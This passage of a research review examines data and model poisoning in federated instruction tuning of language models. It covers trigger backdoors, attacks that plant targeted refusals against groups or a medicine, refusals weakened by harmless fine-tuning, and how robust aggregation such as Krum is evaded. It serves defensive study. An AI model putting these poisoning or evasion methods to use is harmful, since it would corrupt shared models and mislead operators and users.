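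They trained Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions. Ten clients with similar data took part in 100 rounds, using LoRA at rank 4. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Questions | Trigger | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Ordinary adverb | 94.46% | 99.51% |
| TriviaQA | Rare letter strings | 95.10% | 98.21% |
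| SimpleQuestions | Ordinary adverb | 98.47% | 95.16% |
| SimpleQuestions | Rare letter strings | 98.06% | 92.79% |

The ordinary word worked as well as the artificial strings as a trigger. Short factual questions seldom contain such an adverb, which is probably why the clean examples did not counteract it. The word might work less well in conversational data, where people use such adverbs often.

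The attack needed much less poisoned data when every client held some. Its success rate exceeded 70% when 2% of each client's data was poisoned and levelled off near 95% from 6%, with only a marginal loss of accuracy on clean questions. In another experiment, only some clients held poisoned data, always at 10% of their examples. The success rate was below 1% with one affected client in ten and passed 60% with four. With four, 4% of all the data was poisoned, so poisoning 2% spread over every client was at least as effective. Perhaps a client learns the trigger from its first few poisoned examples and gains little from more. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, these percentages would overstate what an attacker needs against larger datasets.

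Defences that look for malicious clients rely on most clients being clean. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Krum, which favours updates close to the others, and FreqFed, which groups updates by their frequency components, kept the attack's success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected, but failed once affected clients became the majority. These results are more favourable than the abstract, where Zhao and colleagues describe such defences as "fundamentally ineffective" in this setting.

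*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested that worse situation with 25 honest clients, each with poison in 10% of its data. The tests combined four types of backdoor with four question sets and four defences (Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FreqFed). The attack success rate stayed above 90% in 50 of the 64 runs. Such a federation has no clean majority to compare clients with, and expelling the affected clients would not help, because they are honest and 90% of their data is good.

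A defence then has to remove poisoned examples instead of whole clients, but only the clients can see the examples. In *ProtegoFed*, each client groups its own examples by the gradients they produce, and the server supplies a shared reference point for clean data. The method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate to zero in all 16 combinations. But it only works if every client cooperates, and a malicious client would keep its poisoned examples.

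### Refusals on a chosen topic

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* describes Subversive Alignment Injection, an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen target. The malicious client's data pairs such questions with polite refusals. The four targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. For the first two, the data also includes the same questions about other genders or parties, with helpful answers, so the model learns to refuse because of the topic rather than the kind of question.

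The federated experiment trained Llama2-7B for 30 rounds, with all ten clients taking part in each. Honest clients had 500 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, including the 3% of safety data described earlier. The malicious share rose to 20%. In the data poisoning version, the attackers trained normally on their 500 poisoned examples. In the model poisoning version, they also changed the training objective to give more weight to mistakes on the targeted questions.

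With 10% of clients malicious, the model refused an average of 58.75% of questions about the four targets after data poisoning and 66.25% after model poisoning. The paper measures bias by the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes, in this case answers. The gaps were about 49 and 60 percentage points, so the model still answered roughly nine in ten comparable questions about others.

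With two malicious clients out of ten and the Democratic Party as the only target, the results were more extreme.

| Attack | Refused, target | Refused, other topics | MT-1 | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.23 | 95 |
| Data poisoning | 95% | 13% | 4.20 | 92.5 |
| Model poisoning | 98% | 2% | 4.18 | 90 |

Model poisoning raised the refusal rate on the target topic by only three points over data poisoning, but it caused far fewer refusals on other topics. With data poisoning, the model declined 13% of questions on other topics, and users might have complained.

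*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* also tests the attack in finished applications, though outside federated learning. In one, 1% of the data used to train a LoRA adapter was poisoned against South Asian patients. After further training on 10,000 medical conversations, the resulting version of the ChatDoctor chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients whose profile gave that ethnicity, but very few of the same questions from others. In a recruitment tool, the model refused to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates, which then scored badly for lack of content. With 1% poisoning, the tool rejected 27% of these CVs, compared with 2% of otherwise identical CVs from other universities.

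These refusals also outlast some further training. Llama2-7B models that had refused around 90% of questions on their targets still refused 19% to 27% after 150 epochs of training on 1,000 instructions about cricket.

### Why induced refusals resemble safety training

A poisoned example pairs a request with a refusal, as a safety training example does, and differs only in that the request is harmless. A filter for harmful content would catch neither the request nor the refusal, and an output filter would not block the finished model's refusals.

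The change to the model is small as well. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* measures how far a model's distribution of responses must move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model already gives a certain kind of response with probability $p$ and the attacker wants probability $\alpha$, the minimum cost is

$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

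Suppose a model refuses 5% of questions on a topic and an attacker wants it to refuse 90%. This requires a KL divergence of about 2.4 nats from the original model. Raising the rate of a false claim from one in 10,000 responses to 90% requires about 8.0 nats, and more if the claim must follow a particular wording. Refusals require a smaller change because the model already produces them. In the federated experiment, the model learned refusal phrases from the honest clients' safety examples, so the attackers only had to attach those phrases to another topic.

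The argument holds when the model is already at least as likely to refuse as to give the attacker's alternative response. The paper also claims that the extra difficulty of inducing a particular wording is sufficient by itself, but its proof does not establish this. If the model already gave the alternative response often, refusal could be harder to induce.

In a federation with two attackers, the updates that induced refusals were closer to the previous round's shared model than honest clients' updates were. The updates that taught compliance with harmful requests were further away than the refusal updates. A rule that discards the most distant updates would therefore tend to discard honest clients' updates before those that induce refusals.

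Filtering the training data does little better, even where someone can inspect it. In a non-federated test, deleting the highest-loss half of the examples removed 48% of the poisoned ones, about as many as random deletion would. Another defence, which uses the model's internal activations, detected conventional backdoors with at least 98% accuracy but induced refusals with only 5% to 13%. It was trained to detect refusals about men but tested on refusals about the Democratic Party.

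If an operator excluded every client that pushes the model towards refusal, it would also exclude the clients with the most safety data. Their updates matter most when other clients are attacking the federation with unaligned data.

### What a safety benchmark would show

A model that refused everything would score 100% on a standard safety benchmark, so these benchmarks cannot detect excessive refusal. The next table compares the attacks. The entries for unaligned data and induced refusals are based on federated experiments. The backdoor entries assume that the model has learned to depend on the trigger, as Llama-2-13B-Chat did.

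| Attack | Safety rate | General helpfulness | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on unaligned data | Falls sharply | Usually changes little | Any varied set of harmful requests |
| Backdoor that unlocks harmful answers | Little change | Little change | Harmful requests that contain the trigger |
| Backdoor that causes refusals | Little change | Little change | Harmless requests that contain the trigger |
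| Induced refusal | Falls slightly | Falls slightly | The same harmless questions about the target and about others |

For induced refusals, the MD-Judge score fell from 95 to 92.5 or 90. On a test of 200 prompts, this is a difference of five or ten responses, which an operator could easily attribute to chance. A benchmark of needless refusals would help only if it happened to cover the target. Backdoors are even harder to find by testing, because the operator would have to guess the trigger.

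### A client that blocks one medicine

Suppose ten hospitals train a shared medical assistant, and one of them uses training examples that teach it to refuse all questions about a particular blood thinner but to answer the same questions about competing drugs helpfully. The assistant would then refuse to tell a patient taking that blood thinner what to do about a missed dose or which painkillers to avoid.

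Success would depend partly on the other hospitals. If they often prescribe the drug, their data contains real answers about it and their updates counteract the refusal in every round, but nothing counteracts it if they hardly ever prescribe the drug. The narrow target also helps the attacker. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, when the attack targeted only the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the training data (20 of 10,000 examples) made Llama2-7B refuse 73% of questions about it. That test was not federated, so the amount needed among ten hospitals could be different.

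Ordinary evaluation would probably miss the attack. If five of the 1,000 questions in a medical exam concern the drug, refusing all five would lower the score by at most half a percentage point, and the safety rate would hardly change.

It is hard to decide whether this is an attack. The client might be acting for a rival manufacturer, or it might be a cautious hospital that has seen patients bleed after taking a chatbot's advice and believes that only a doctor should discuss the drug. Both could upload the same update from the same examples. No detector can separate them, whether it examines updates, data or the finished model, because they differ only in their reasons.

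The federation can agree beforehand on what the assistant should refuse, then test for departures from that rule. The server could run the same 20 questions about each of 1,000 medicines, or 20,000 prompts in total. If the model refuses 18 of the 20 for one drug and an average of one for each of the others, the gap is 85 percentage points, and a pharmacist can judge whether the drug warrants it, as a strong opioid might.

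An attacker could evade this test by adding a condition, such as making the model refuse only for patients from one ethnic group. Covering ten groups would raise the number of prompts to 200,000, which is still feasible, but no list can cover every possible trigger. If the test finds the blocked medicine, the honest hospitals can add questions about it, with answers, to their data, even if secure aggregation hides which client was responsible.

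## Unsafe data held by honest participants

Federated instruction tuning can make a model less safe even when no client is an attacker. Some honest clients unknowingly train on toxic or harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. A content filter can help only with the first problem, so the second needs a different remedy.

### Toxic text in private data

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes unsafe data held by honest clients as unintended data poisoning. It assumes that each client's dataset mixes clean and toxic examples, and that the client does not know about the toxic ones, which may come from personal chat logs or unfiltered web pages. A company that trains a model centrally can run a safety filter over such data first, but a federation's server cannot, because the data stays on the clients' devices. FedDetox therefore runs the filter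 on those devices.

Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, has eight billion parameters, too many to run on most clients' devices. Zhu and colleagues therefore used it to train MobileBERT, which has only 25 million. They collected over 14,000 examples, 40% of them malicious, and trained MobileBERT to match both Llama Guard's probabilities and the correct labels. If Llama Guard rates a prompt 70% likely to be unsafe, MobileBERT learns to give a similar probability, which carries more information than a safe or unsafe label. The correct labels compensate for unsafe examples that Llama Guard misses. The server trains the classifier once and sends it to every client.

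Before each training step, the classifier reads the prompts and flags any whose probability of being unsafe exceeds a threshold. FedDetox then turns each flagged example into a lesson in refusal. It trains the shared model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

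Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. For a flagged prompt, the preferred response is a standard refusal and the rejected one is the client's original answer.

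Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, over 100 rounds, with two of the ten clients taking part in each round. The first three rows below give the attack success rate. DAN is a collection of role-play prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and TAP is an automated method that repeatedly revises such prompts. XSTest measures how often a model answers unsafe prompts and how often it answers safe prompts that look unsafe.

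| Test | Original model | Unfiltered federation | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| DAN | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| TAP | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts answered | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.4% |

Training on the unfiltered data almost tripled the attack success rate on AdvBench, and FedDetox removed most of the increase. On DAN, the toxic data made the model slightly more resistant. The original model already failed on most of the DAN prompts, so the test could show little further damage.

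FedDetox restored truthfulness less well. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, a federation with only harmless data scored 45.8%. The score fell to 33.9% with toxic data and recovered to 38.9% with FedDetox.

The experiment is a severe test because 40% of the roughly 16,000 prompts were harmful and came with compliant responses. It differs from deliberate training on harmful answers only in motive. It shows how such data affects a model, but not how much of it real clients hold.

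Most of FedDetox's benefit comes from the refusals it adds. When Zhu and colleagues discarded the flagged examples, the AdvBench success rate fell from 30.8% to 25.6%. When they replaced them with refusals, it fell to 14.0%. They explain that a model which never sees toxic prompts does not learn where to refuse. However, 25.6% is more than twice the original model's rate, so either the classifier missed many toxic examples or training on the remaining clean data weakened the model's refusals. Zhu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the classifier that would help decide between these explanations.

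### A filter combined with constitutional training

Noh and Baek (2025) report the accuracy of their safety filter in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*. They simulated 20 clients, each with 1,000 examples from SQuARe, a collection of sensitive questions with answers that annotators labelled acceptable or unacceptable. About 30% of each client's answers were unacceptable. The server started from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and sampled five clients per round for 50 rounds.

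Noh and Baek used Llama Guard 3 itself as the filter, giving it each question together with its answer. Without further training, it found only 0.5% of the unacceptable answers, perhaps because many of them were biased or speculative and few were openly dangerous. A small classifier that learns from Llama Guard, as FedDetox's does, could have the same weakness. After Noh and Baek fine-tuned the filter on 20,000 other SQuARe answers, it found 73.7% of the unacceptable ones, and 56.7% of the answers it flagged were unacceptable.

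At these rates, the filter would have removed about 4,400 of the 6,000 unacceptable answers and missed 1,600. It would also have removed about 3,400 of the 14,000 acceptable ones, or 24%. The unacceptable share of the training data would fall from 30% to about 13%, so even a specially trained filter leaves a good deal of harmful data.

Noh and Baek's second measure was constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model gives a harmful answer to a prompt designed to elicit one, then criticises the answer against written principles and revises it. Supervised training teaches the model to give the revised answer from the start, and DPO teaches it to prefer that answer to the original. The server applies this training to the combined model at the end of every round, using its own prompts, so the training needs no client data.

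The next table shows their results with FedAvg. The AdvBench column gives the Rule safety rate, and the HHH column measures how often the model picks the safer of two responses.

| Training | AdvBench safety | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.6% | 60.0% | 6.8 |
| Federated, no safeguards | 72.5% | 49.3% | 2.7 |
| With filter | 81.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 |
| With constitutional training | 96.2% | 57.3% | 5.8 |
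| With both | 96.3% | 63.7% | 6.1 |

The abstract's gain of "over 20%" on AdvBench corresponds to a rise of 23.8 points, from 72.5% to 96.3%. Constitutional training alone adds 23.7 points, and the filter alone adds 8.7. When combined with constitutional training, the filter adds almost nothing further on AdvBench but 6.4 points on HHH. Results were similar with SCAFFOLD, a variant of FedAvg that corrects for differences between clients' data. With SCAFFOLD, using both measures raised the safety rate from 72.7% to 97.1%.

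Constitutional training takes more computation than filtering. One pass through its dataset took about 80 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, so Noh and Baek limited it to 50 steps per round, which took 3.2 minutes. They report that this cut the time by 96% and preserved safety performance, but they never ran the full version for comparison. Even the short version took about 160 minutes over the whole run, compared with 140 minutes for the federated training itself. Fine-tuning the filter took another hour. Filtering one client's 1,000 examples took about a minute on a single A100, which a hospital might own but a phone user would not.

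Noh and Baek did not run a federation on the acceptable answers alone, so their figures cannot show how much of the damage came from the unacceptable ones. Helpfulness, measured by MT-Bench, fell from 6.8 to 2.7, and removing most of the unacceptable answers lowered it further, to 2.4, which suggests that something else about the data or the training contributed.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

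Experiments outside federated learning show that fine-tuning on harmless data alone can seriously damage a model's safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples from Alpaca and then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Trained parameters | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
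|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training all parameters on only 100 harmless examples removed most of the refusals. LoRA, the usual choice in federations, prevented this at first, but with 5,000 examples the Llama model complied with almost half of the harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed little.

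The fine-tuning task also matters. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on mathematics, film-review sentiment or programming. They repeated each run with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The last column shows these poisoned runs with a small amount of replayed safety data added.

| Task | Attack success, harmless data | With 10% harmful data | With 10% harmful data and replay |
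|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% | 76.7% | 2.3% |
| Sentiment | 6.2% | 78.3% | 5.9% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 86.9% | 1.7% |

On the sentiment task, the harmful examples caused nearly all the damage, and filtering them out perfectly would have prevented it. On mathematics, training on the harmless data alone raised the success rate to 66.0%, so a perfect filter would have achieved little. Replay worked on both tasks. It mixes stored harmful prompts into the fine-tuning data and penalises the model when its outputs depart from those it gave after safety training. The stored prompts amounted to 5% of the task data.

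Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill as it learns a new one. Guo and colleagues argue that the last layers no longer turn the model's recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance. Training on ten safety examples also brought the attack success rate back to zero after the model had been trained on 100 harmless ones. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge of what is harmful.

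Another explanation is that a minority of harmless examples cause the damage because their training signal happens to oppose safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The attack success rate still exceeded 52%, so conflicting examples can make the damage worse but are not necessary for it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including that safety training affects mainly the first few words of a response, and that models tend to revert to what they learned in their much larger pre-training.

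Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training on ordinary harmless data did little damage to a model's safety. After training on 1,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.13 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. It scored 2.82 after training on helpful answers to harmless requests that it had often refused before training. Llama Guard flagged none of these examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learns to replace refusal with compliance, and that this can spread to harmful requests. In a controlled comparison, they trained the model on four versions of the same 100 requests, with identical answers. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions, and the harmfulness scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively.

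The amount of data probably explains part of the disagreement about ordinary examples. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LoRA protected the Llama model with 100 examples but not with 5,000. Alssum and colleagues also started from a model they had made safe themselves, and its refusals may have been less robust than those of a commercial chat model.

### Evidence from federations

Few federated experiments measure this second kind of loss. Li and colleagues' runs without malicious clients come closest, because they started from chat models and trained only on medicine or mathematics. But Li and colleagues used these runs mainly as a baseline for the attack, and did not test how the loss depends on the number of clients, the amount of data or the averaging.

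Other federations without attackers, including those of Ye and colleagues, started from pre-trained models, so their scores do not show whether harmless data removes existing refusals. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* has the same limitation. Its ten honest clients produced a model with an MD-Judge score of 38.5 when they had only Alpaca data, compared with 95 when they had safety data. Zhu and colleagues' federation made a pre-trained model safer with harmless data, but this was preference data, from which the model also learns which responses to avoid.

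The size of these federations is a concern because ten clients with 500 examples each hold 5,000 in total, the amount at which LoRA stopped protecting Guo and colleagues' Llama model. Averaging might reduce the loss of safety by cancelling some of the differences between clients, but not if harmless training moves every client's model in the same damaging direction.

### What a client-side filter cannot enforce

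A filter on the client's device runs before the upload, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. But a malicious client can switch it off without the server knowing, and an honest client might disable it to save time or battery.

Honest clients that filter their data may still help against attackers if they replace toxic examples with refusals, because this gives the federation more aligned data to offset the unaligned data. Zhu and colleagues' experiments had no malicious clients, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

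### Useful data that looks harmful

Zhu and colleagues mention a developer debugging vulnerable code as a source of toxic data, but a federation may also want this data. Suppose the developer asks why a login page exposes other users' records, pastes in the faulty code and receives a corrected version. FedDetox's classifier reads only the prompt, which describes a security hole, and might flag it. If the client discarded the example, the model would miss one example of secure programming. Under FedDetox, the client would instead train the model to prefer a refusal to the correct repair. Replacing the response with a refusal therefore does more damage than deleting the example when the classifier is wrong, although it protects better when the classifier is right.

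A filter that also checks the answer could recognise the repair. It could also catch an unsafe answer to an ordinary question. In Noh and Baek's example, someone asks whether it is a good time to buy a company's shares and receives a strong recommendation with no mention of risk. A filter that checks only the prompt would probably keep this example.

Reading the answer is less helpful for judging whether a toxicologist's notes are safe to train on. An answer may state the fatal dose of a medicine and its antidote. An emergency doctor needs both, but a public chatbot might have good reason to withhold the dose. The right decision therefore depends on who will use the finished model.

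Errors of this kind mostly affect specialists. If ten clients hold 1,000 examples each, and the filter deletes 600 of the toxicologist's but none of the others', the toxicologist's weight in FedAvg falls from 10% to about 4%. The deletion may seem harmless because it removes only 6% of the federation's data.

Keeping the notes also has a drawback. A chat model may at first refuse some of the toxicologist's questions, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that training it to answer them could weaken its refusals of other requests. Adding safety data should counteract this, but it can make the model refuse more of the toxicologist's questions. In Alssum and colleagues' poisoned runs, replay raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful from about 1% to between 9% and 16%.

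The federation can reduce these errors by using replacement only when the classifier is nearly certain and letting clients review the doubtful examples, since they are allowed to read their own data. It should also test the finished model on legitimate questions from each profession, because a general benchmark such as XSTest could miss needless refusals that mainly affect one profession, such as toxicologists.

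## Why robust aggregation misses these attacks

Since a malicious client can switch off a filter on its own device, the server also needs a defence that works on what the clients upload. Robust aggregation, which predates federated instruction tuning, is one such defence. Ye and colleagues tested six robust aggregation rules against clients that train on harmful answers, and none came close to restoring the model's safety. They attribute this failure to how closely the malicious updates resemble honest ones.

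This explanation is only partly right. DnC, one of the six rules, and another robust rule both stopped a very similar attack when all the honest clients had medical data. Also, each rule received only three updates per round in Ye and colleagues' main experiments, too few for at least one of the rules to work as designed.

### The six rules

| Rule | How the server combines the updates |
|---|---|
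| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest |
| Krum | Selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours |
| DnC (divide-and-conquer) | Finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the clients furthest along it |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar to each other |
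| Residual | Fits a line through the clients' values for each parameter and gives less weight to clients far from it |

Krum is the best known of these. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can force any weighted average to whatever value it likes, as client 3 could have done in the earlier three-client example. They proposed Krum as a replacement. If $n$ clients upload updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and the server expects up to $f$ attackers, each update receives a score:

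$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The set $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The server applies only the update with the lowest score. The sum leaves out distant updates because attackers could otherwise cooperate. One could upload an extreme value that moves the centre of all the updates away from the honest clients, and another could upload that centre, which would then have the lowest score.

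Suppose that five clients change one parameter and the server expects one attacker. Each score then uses the two nearest updates.

| Client | Change | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 0.0004 + 0.0036 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | +0.12 | 0.0004 + 0.0016 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | +0.16 | 0.0016 + 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 4 | +0.20 | 0.0016 + 0.0064 | 0.0080 |
| 5 (attacker) | −3.05 | 9.9225 + 10.0489 | 19.9714 |

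Krum selects client 2's change of +0.12, whereas a plain average would give −0.49.

But if the attacker uploads +0.15, its score is 0.0001 + 0.0009 = 0.0010, the lowest of the five. Krum then applies the attacker's update and discards all four honest ones, whereas FedAvg would have given the attacker only a fifth of the weight. With a single parameter, +0.15 has nearly the same effect as +0.12. But a real update changes millions of parameters, and Krum measures only the total distance across all of them, so an update can be close to the others and still differ in the few parameters that matter for safety.

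### The argument that malicious updates look ordinary

Ye and colleagues' argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Robust aggregation works by removing or weakening outlying updates.
2. Training a model to answer a harmful request in detail is much like training it to answer an ordinary request in detail.
3. Malicious updates are therefore not outliers, and robust aggregation leaves them in.

FoolsGold does not fit the description of robust aggregation, because it penalises clients whose updates are too similar. It is designed to stop an attacker who controls several clients and trains them all towards the same goal. The argument covers FoolsGold only if the malicious updates are also no more similar to one another than honest updates are.

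The two kinds of training are only partly alike, since honest clients' refusals conflict with the attackers' data, but that may be enough to defeat a rule based on distance. Suppose a client's ordinary training moves the model by 1 unit, and harmful data adds 0.1 units in a perpendicular direction that weakens refusals. The length of the update rises to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, and its cosine similarity to the ordinary update is 0.995, where 1 means the same direction. Honest clients with different data could easily differ from one another by more than that. If refusal depends on only a few directions in parameter space, an attacker can do great damage with only a small change in the distance Krum measures.

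In the same example, a server that knew which direction to measure would find 0.1 units in the attacker's update and almost none in the others. Updates that look alike as a whole can therefore still be separable, which limits the argument. Tao and colleagues report that LoRA updates do show distinct behaviour.

To support their conclusion, Ye and colleagues mapped the cosine similarity between every pair of client updates at round 100. Of the ten clients, two trained on each of five datasets: LMSYS-Chat, WildChat, a third ordinary instruction set, BeaverTails and the generated attack data. The map showed no visible grouping of honest or malicious clients. Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and Residual all gave some weight to malicious clients, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest ones. This version of Krum was probably Multi-Krum, since the original would have given zero weight to nine of the ten clients.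 *PIRATE* (2019) explains that Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the best scores.

This evidence comes only from round 100, the last round, of one federation, and the conditions favoured the attackers. By then the training schedule had lowered the learning rate, and the model had probably already learned to comply, so the harmful examples would have produced only small changes. Updates from an early round might have been easier to tell apart. The honest clients also used three different datasets, whereas in the main experiments they all used the same one. Greater variety among honest updates makes a malicious update harder to distinguish.

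### How much the rules helped

The next table shows the effect of each aggregation rule in Ye and colleagues' main experiments, in percentage points. Each cell gives the change in the Rule safety rate, then the change in the MD-Judge rate. The first row shows the loss the attack caused under FedAvg, and the other rows show each rule's change relative to FedAvg under attack.

| | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
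|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from the attack | −33.07 / −40.19 | −39.61 / −54.80 | −40.39 / −30.96 | −48.46 / −37.49 |
| Median | −1.16 / −2.11 | +5.00 / +2.30 | +2.70 / −1.73 | +9.42 / +4.41 |
| Trimmed mean | −3.85 / +0.39 | −1.35 / −1.73 | +2.70 / +1.73 | +1.34 / +0.18 |
| Krum | +5.57 / +1.92 | +7.11 / +5.38 | +1.35 / −2.89 | +8.46 / +2.11 |
| DnC | +6.15 / −0.58 | +5.77 / +0.77 | +2.50 / −5.19 | +15.00 / +3.26 |
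| FoolsGold | −2.89 / −0.96 | −1.73 / +0.77 | −1.15 / −1.35 | +0.20 / +0.57 |
| Residual | −2.31 / −2.31 | +0.96 / −1.16 | −1.15 / −1.54 | +0.96 / +0.37 |

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Krum raised the MD-Judge rate more than any other rule, but only by 1.92 points, from 25.96% to 27.88%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the gain is ten responses. Removing attackers probably did not cause it, because Krum also scored 1.92 points above FedAvg in a WildChat federation that had no attackers.

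Ten of the 48 changes in the table are larger than the "at most 4% absolute improvement" that Ye and colleagues report for existing defences in their abstract. The figure is wrong for both measures. DnC raised the Rule rate by 15.00 points with WildChat and generated attack data, and Krum raised the MD-Judge rate by 5.38 points with LMSYS-Chat and generated data.

Krum and DnC helped a little, and fairly consistently. Ye and colleagues tested both in eight federations with 30% malicious clients, including the larger federations, the one with programming data and the one based on Mistral-7B. Both methods raised the Rule rate in all eight, by an average of about 6 points for Krum and 7 for DnC. The MD-Judge rate, available for seven of the eight, rose by an average of only about 2 points for Krum and 1 for DnC. Some of the extra refusal phrases may have come in responses that then complied.

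These gains are small compared with the damage. Even in DnC's best case, the Rule rate rose only from 30.58% to 45.58%, compared with 79.04% without an attack, and the MD-Judge rate reached 9.04%. The abstract understates what the aggregation rules achieved, but an operator still could not rely on any of them in this federation.

### Medical and mathematical federations

Li and colleagues' attack on chat models is a fairer test of robust aggregation, because every client took part in every round. Li and colleagues tried four rules on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct with 12 honest clients and three malicious ones. The rules were the median, DnC, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and ClippedClustering, which shortens unusually long updates, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench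 after 20 rounds.

| Rule | Honest data: medical | Mathematics | Half medical, half mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

With medical data, DnC and ClippedClustering stopped the attack almost completely. The model was as safe as before training, and its medical accuracy was nearly as high as with plain averaging (about 64% in all three cases). Both rules compare whole updates, so the malicious updates must have been outliers here. Harmful training therefore doesn't always produce ordinary-looking updates.

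Whether a malicious update is an outlier depends on how similar the honest updates are to one another. If twelve honest clients all train on medical exam questions, their updates are similar, and those of three attackers training on harmful conversations stand apart. If six of the honest clients switch to mathematics, the honest updates differ greatly, and the attackers' updates may be no further from the medical ones than the mathematics ones are. If the attackers' updates happen to resemble those of one honest group, a rule that keeps the largest group of similar updates keeps the attackers too, and their weight rises from 20% (3 of 15) to 33% (3 of 9).

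Li and colleagues attribute the rules' failures to this kind of variety in the data. That cannot explain why DnC raised the attack success rate from 49.5% to 85.5% on mathematics, where the honest clients' data was as uniform as in the medical federation. DnC may have discarded honest clients instead of attackers, which would have given the attackers more weight than under plain averaging. An operator who had tested DnC only on the medical federation would have had no warning of this failure.

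The results with medical data are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' backdoor tests, where the clients also had similar data and Krum worked as long as most clients were clean. Robust aggregation therefore seems most useful when many honest clients do the same narrow task. But federated instruction tuning is attractive partly because the participants hold different data, and this variety makes the aggregation rules less reliable.

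### Three updates are too few

In Ye and colleagues' main experiments, the server sampled three of the ten clients in each round, so the robust rules compared only three updates at a time. With three attackers among the ten clients, the 120 possible samples divide as follows:

| Attackers among the three sampled | Combinations | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 29.2% |
| 1 | 63 | 52.5% |
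| 2 | 21 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8% |

At least one attacker takes part in 70.8% of rounds, and attackers form the majority in 18.3%, or about 18 of the 100 rounds. Although honest clients are a clear majority of the federation, they are a minority in those rounds, so an aggregation rule that relies on the majority favours the attackers.

Even a perfect majority rule would leave the attackers with a good deal of influence. A rule that always kept the larger side among the three updates and discarded the other would give the attackers no weight in rounds with one attacker and all the weight in rounds with two or three. Their average weight over the whole run would be 18.3%, compared with 30% under FedAvg. Even a single attacker, with an average weight of 10%, did clear damage in Ye and colleagues' tests.

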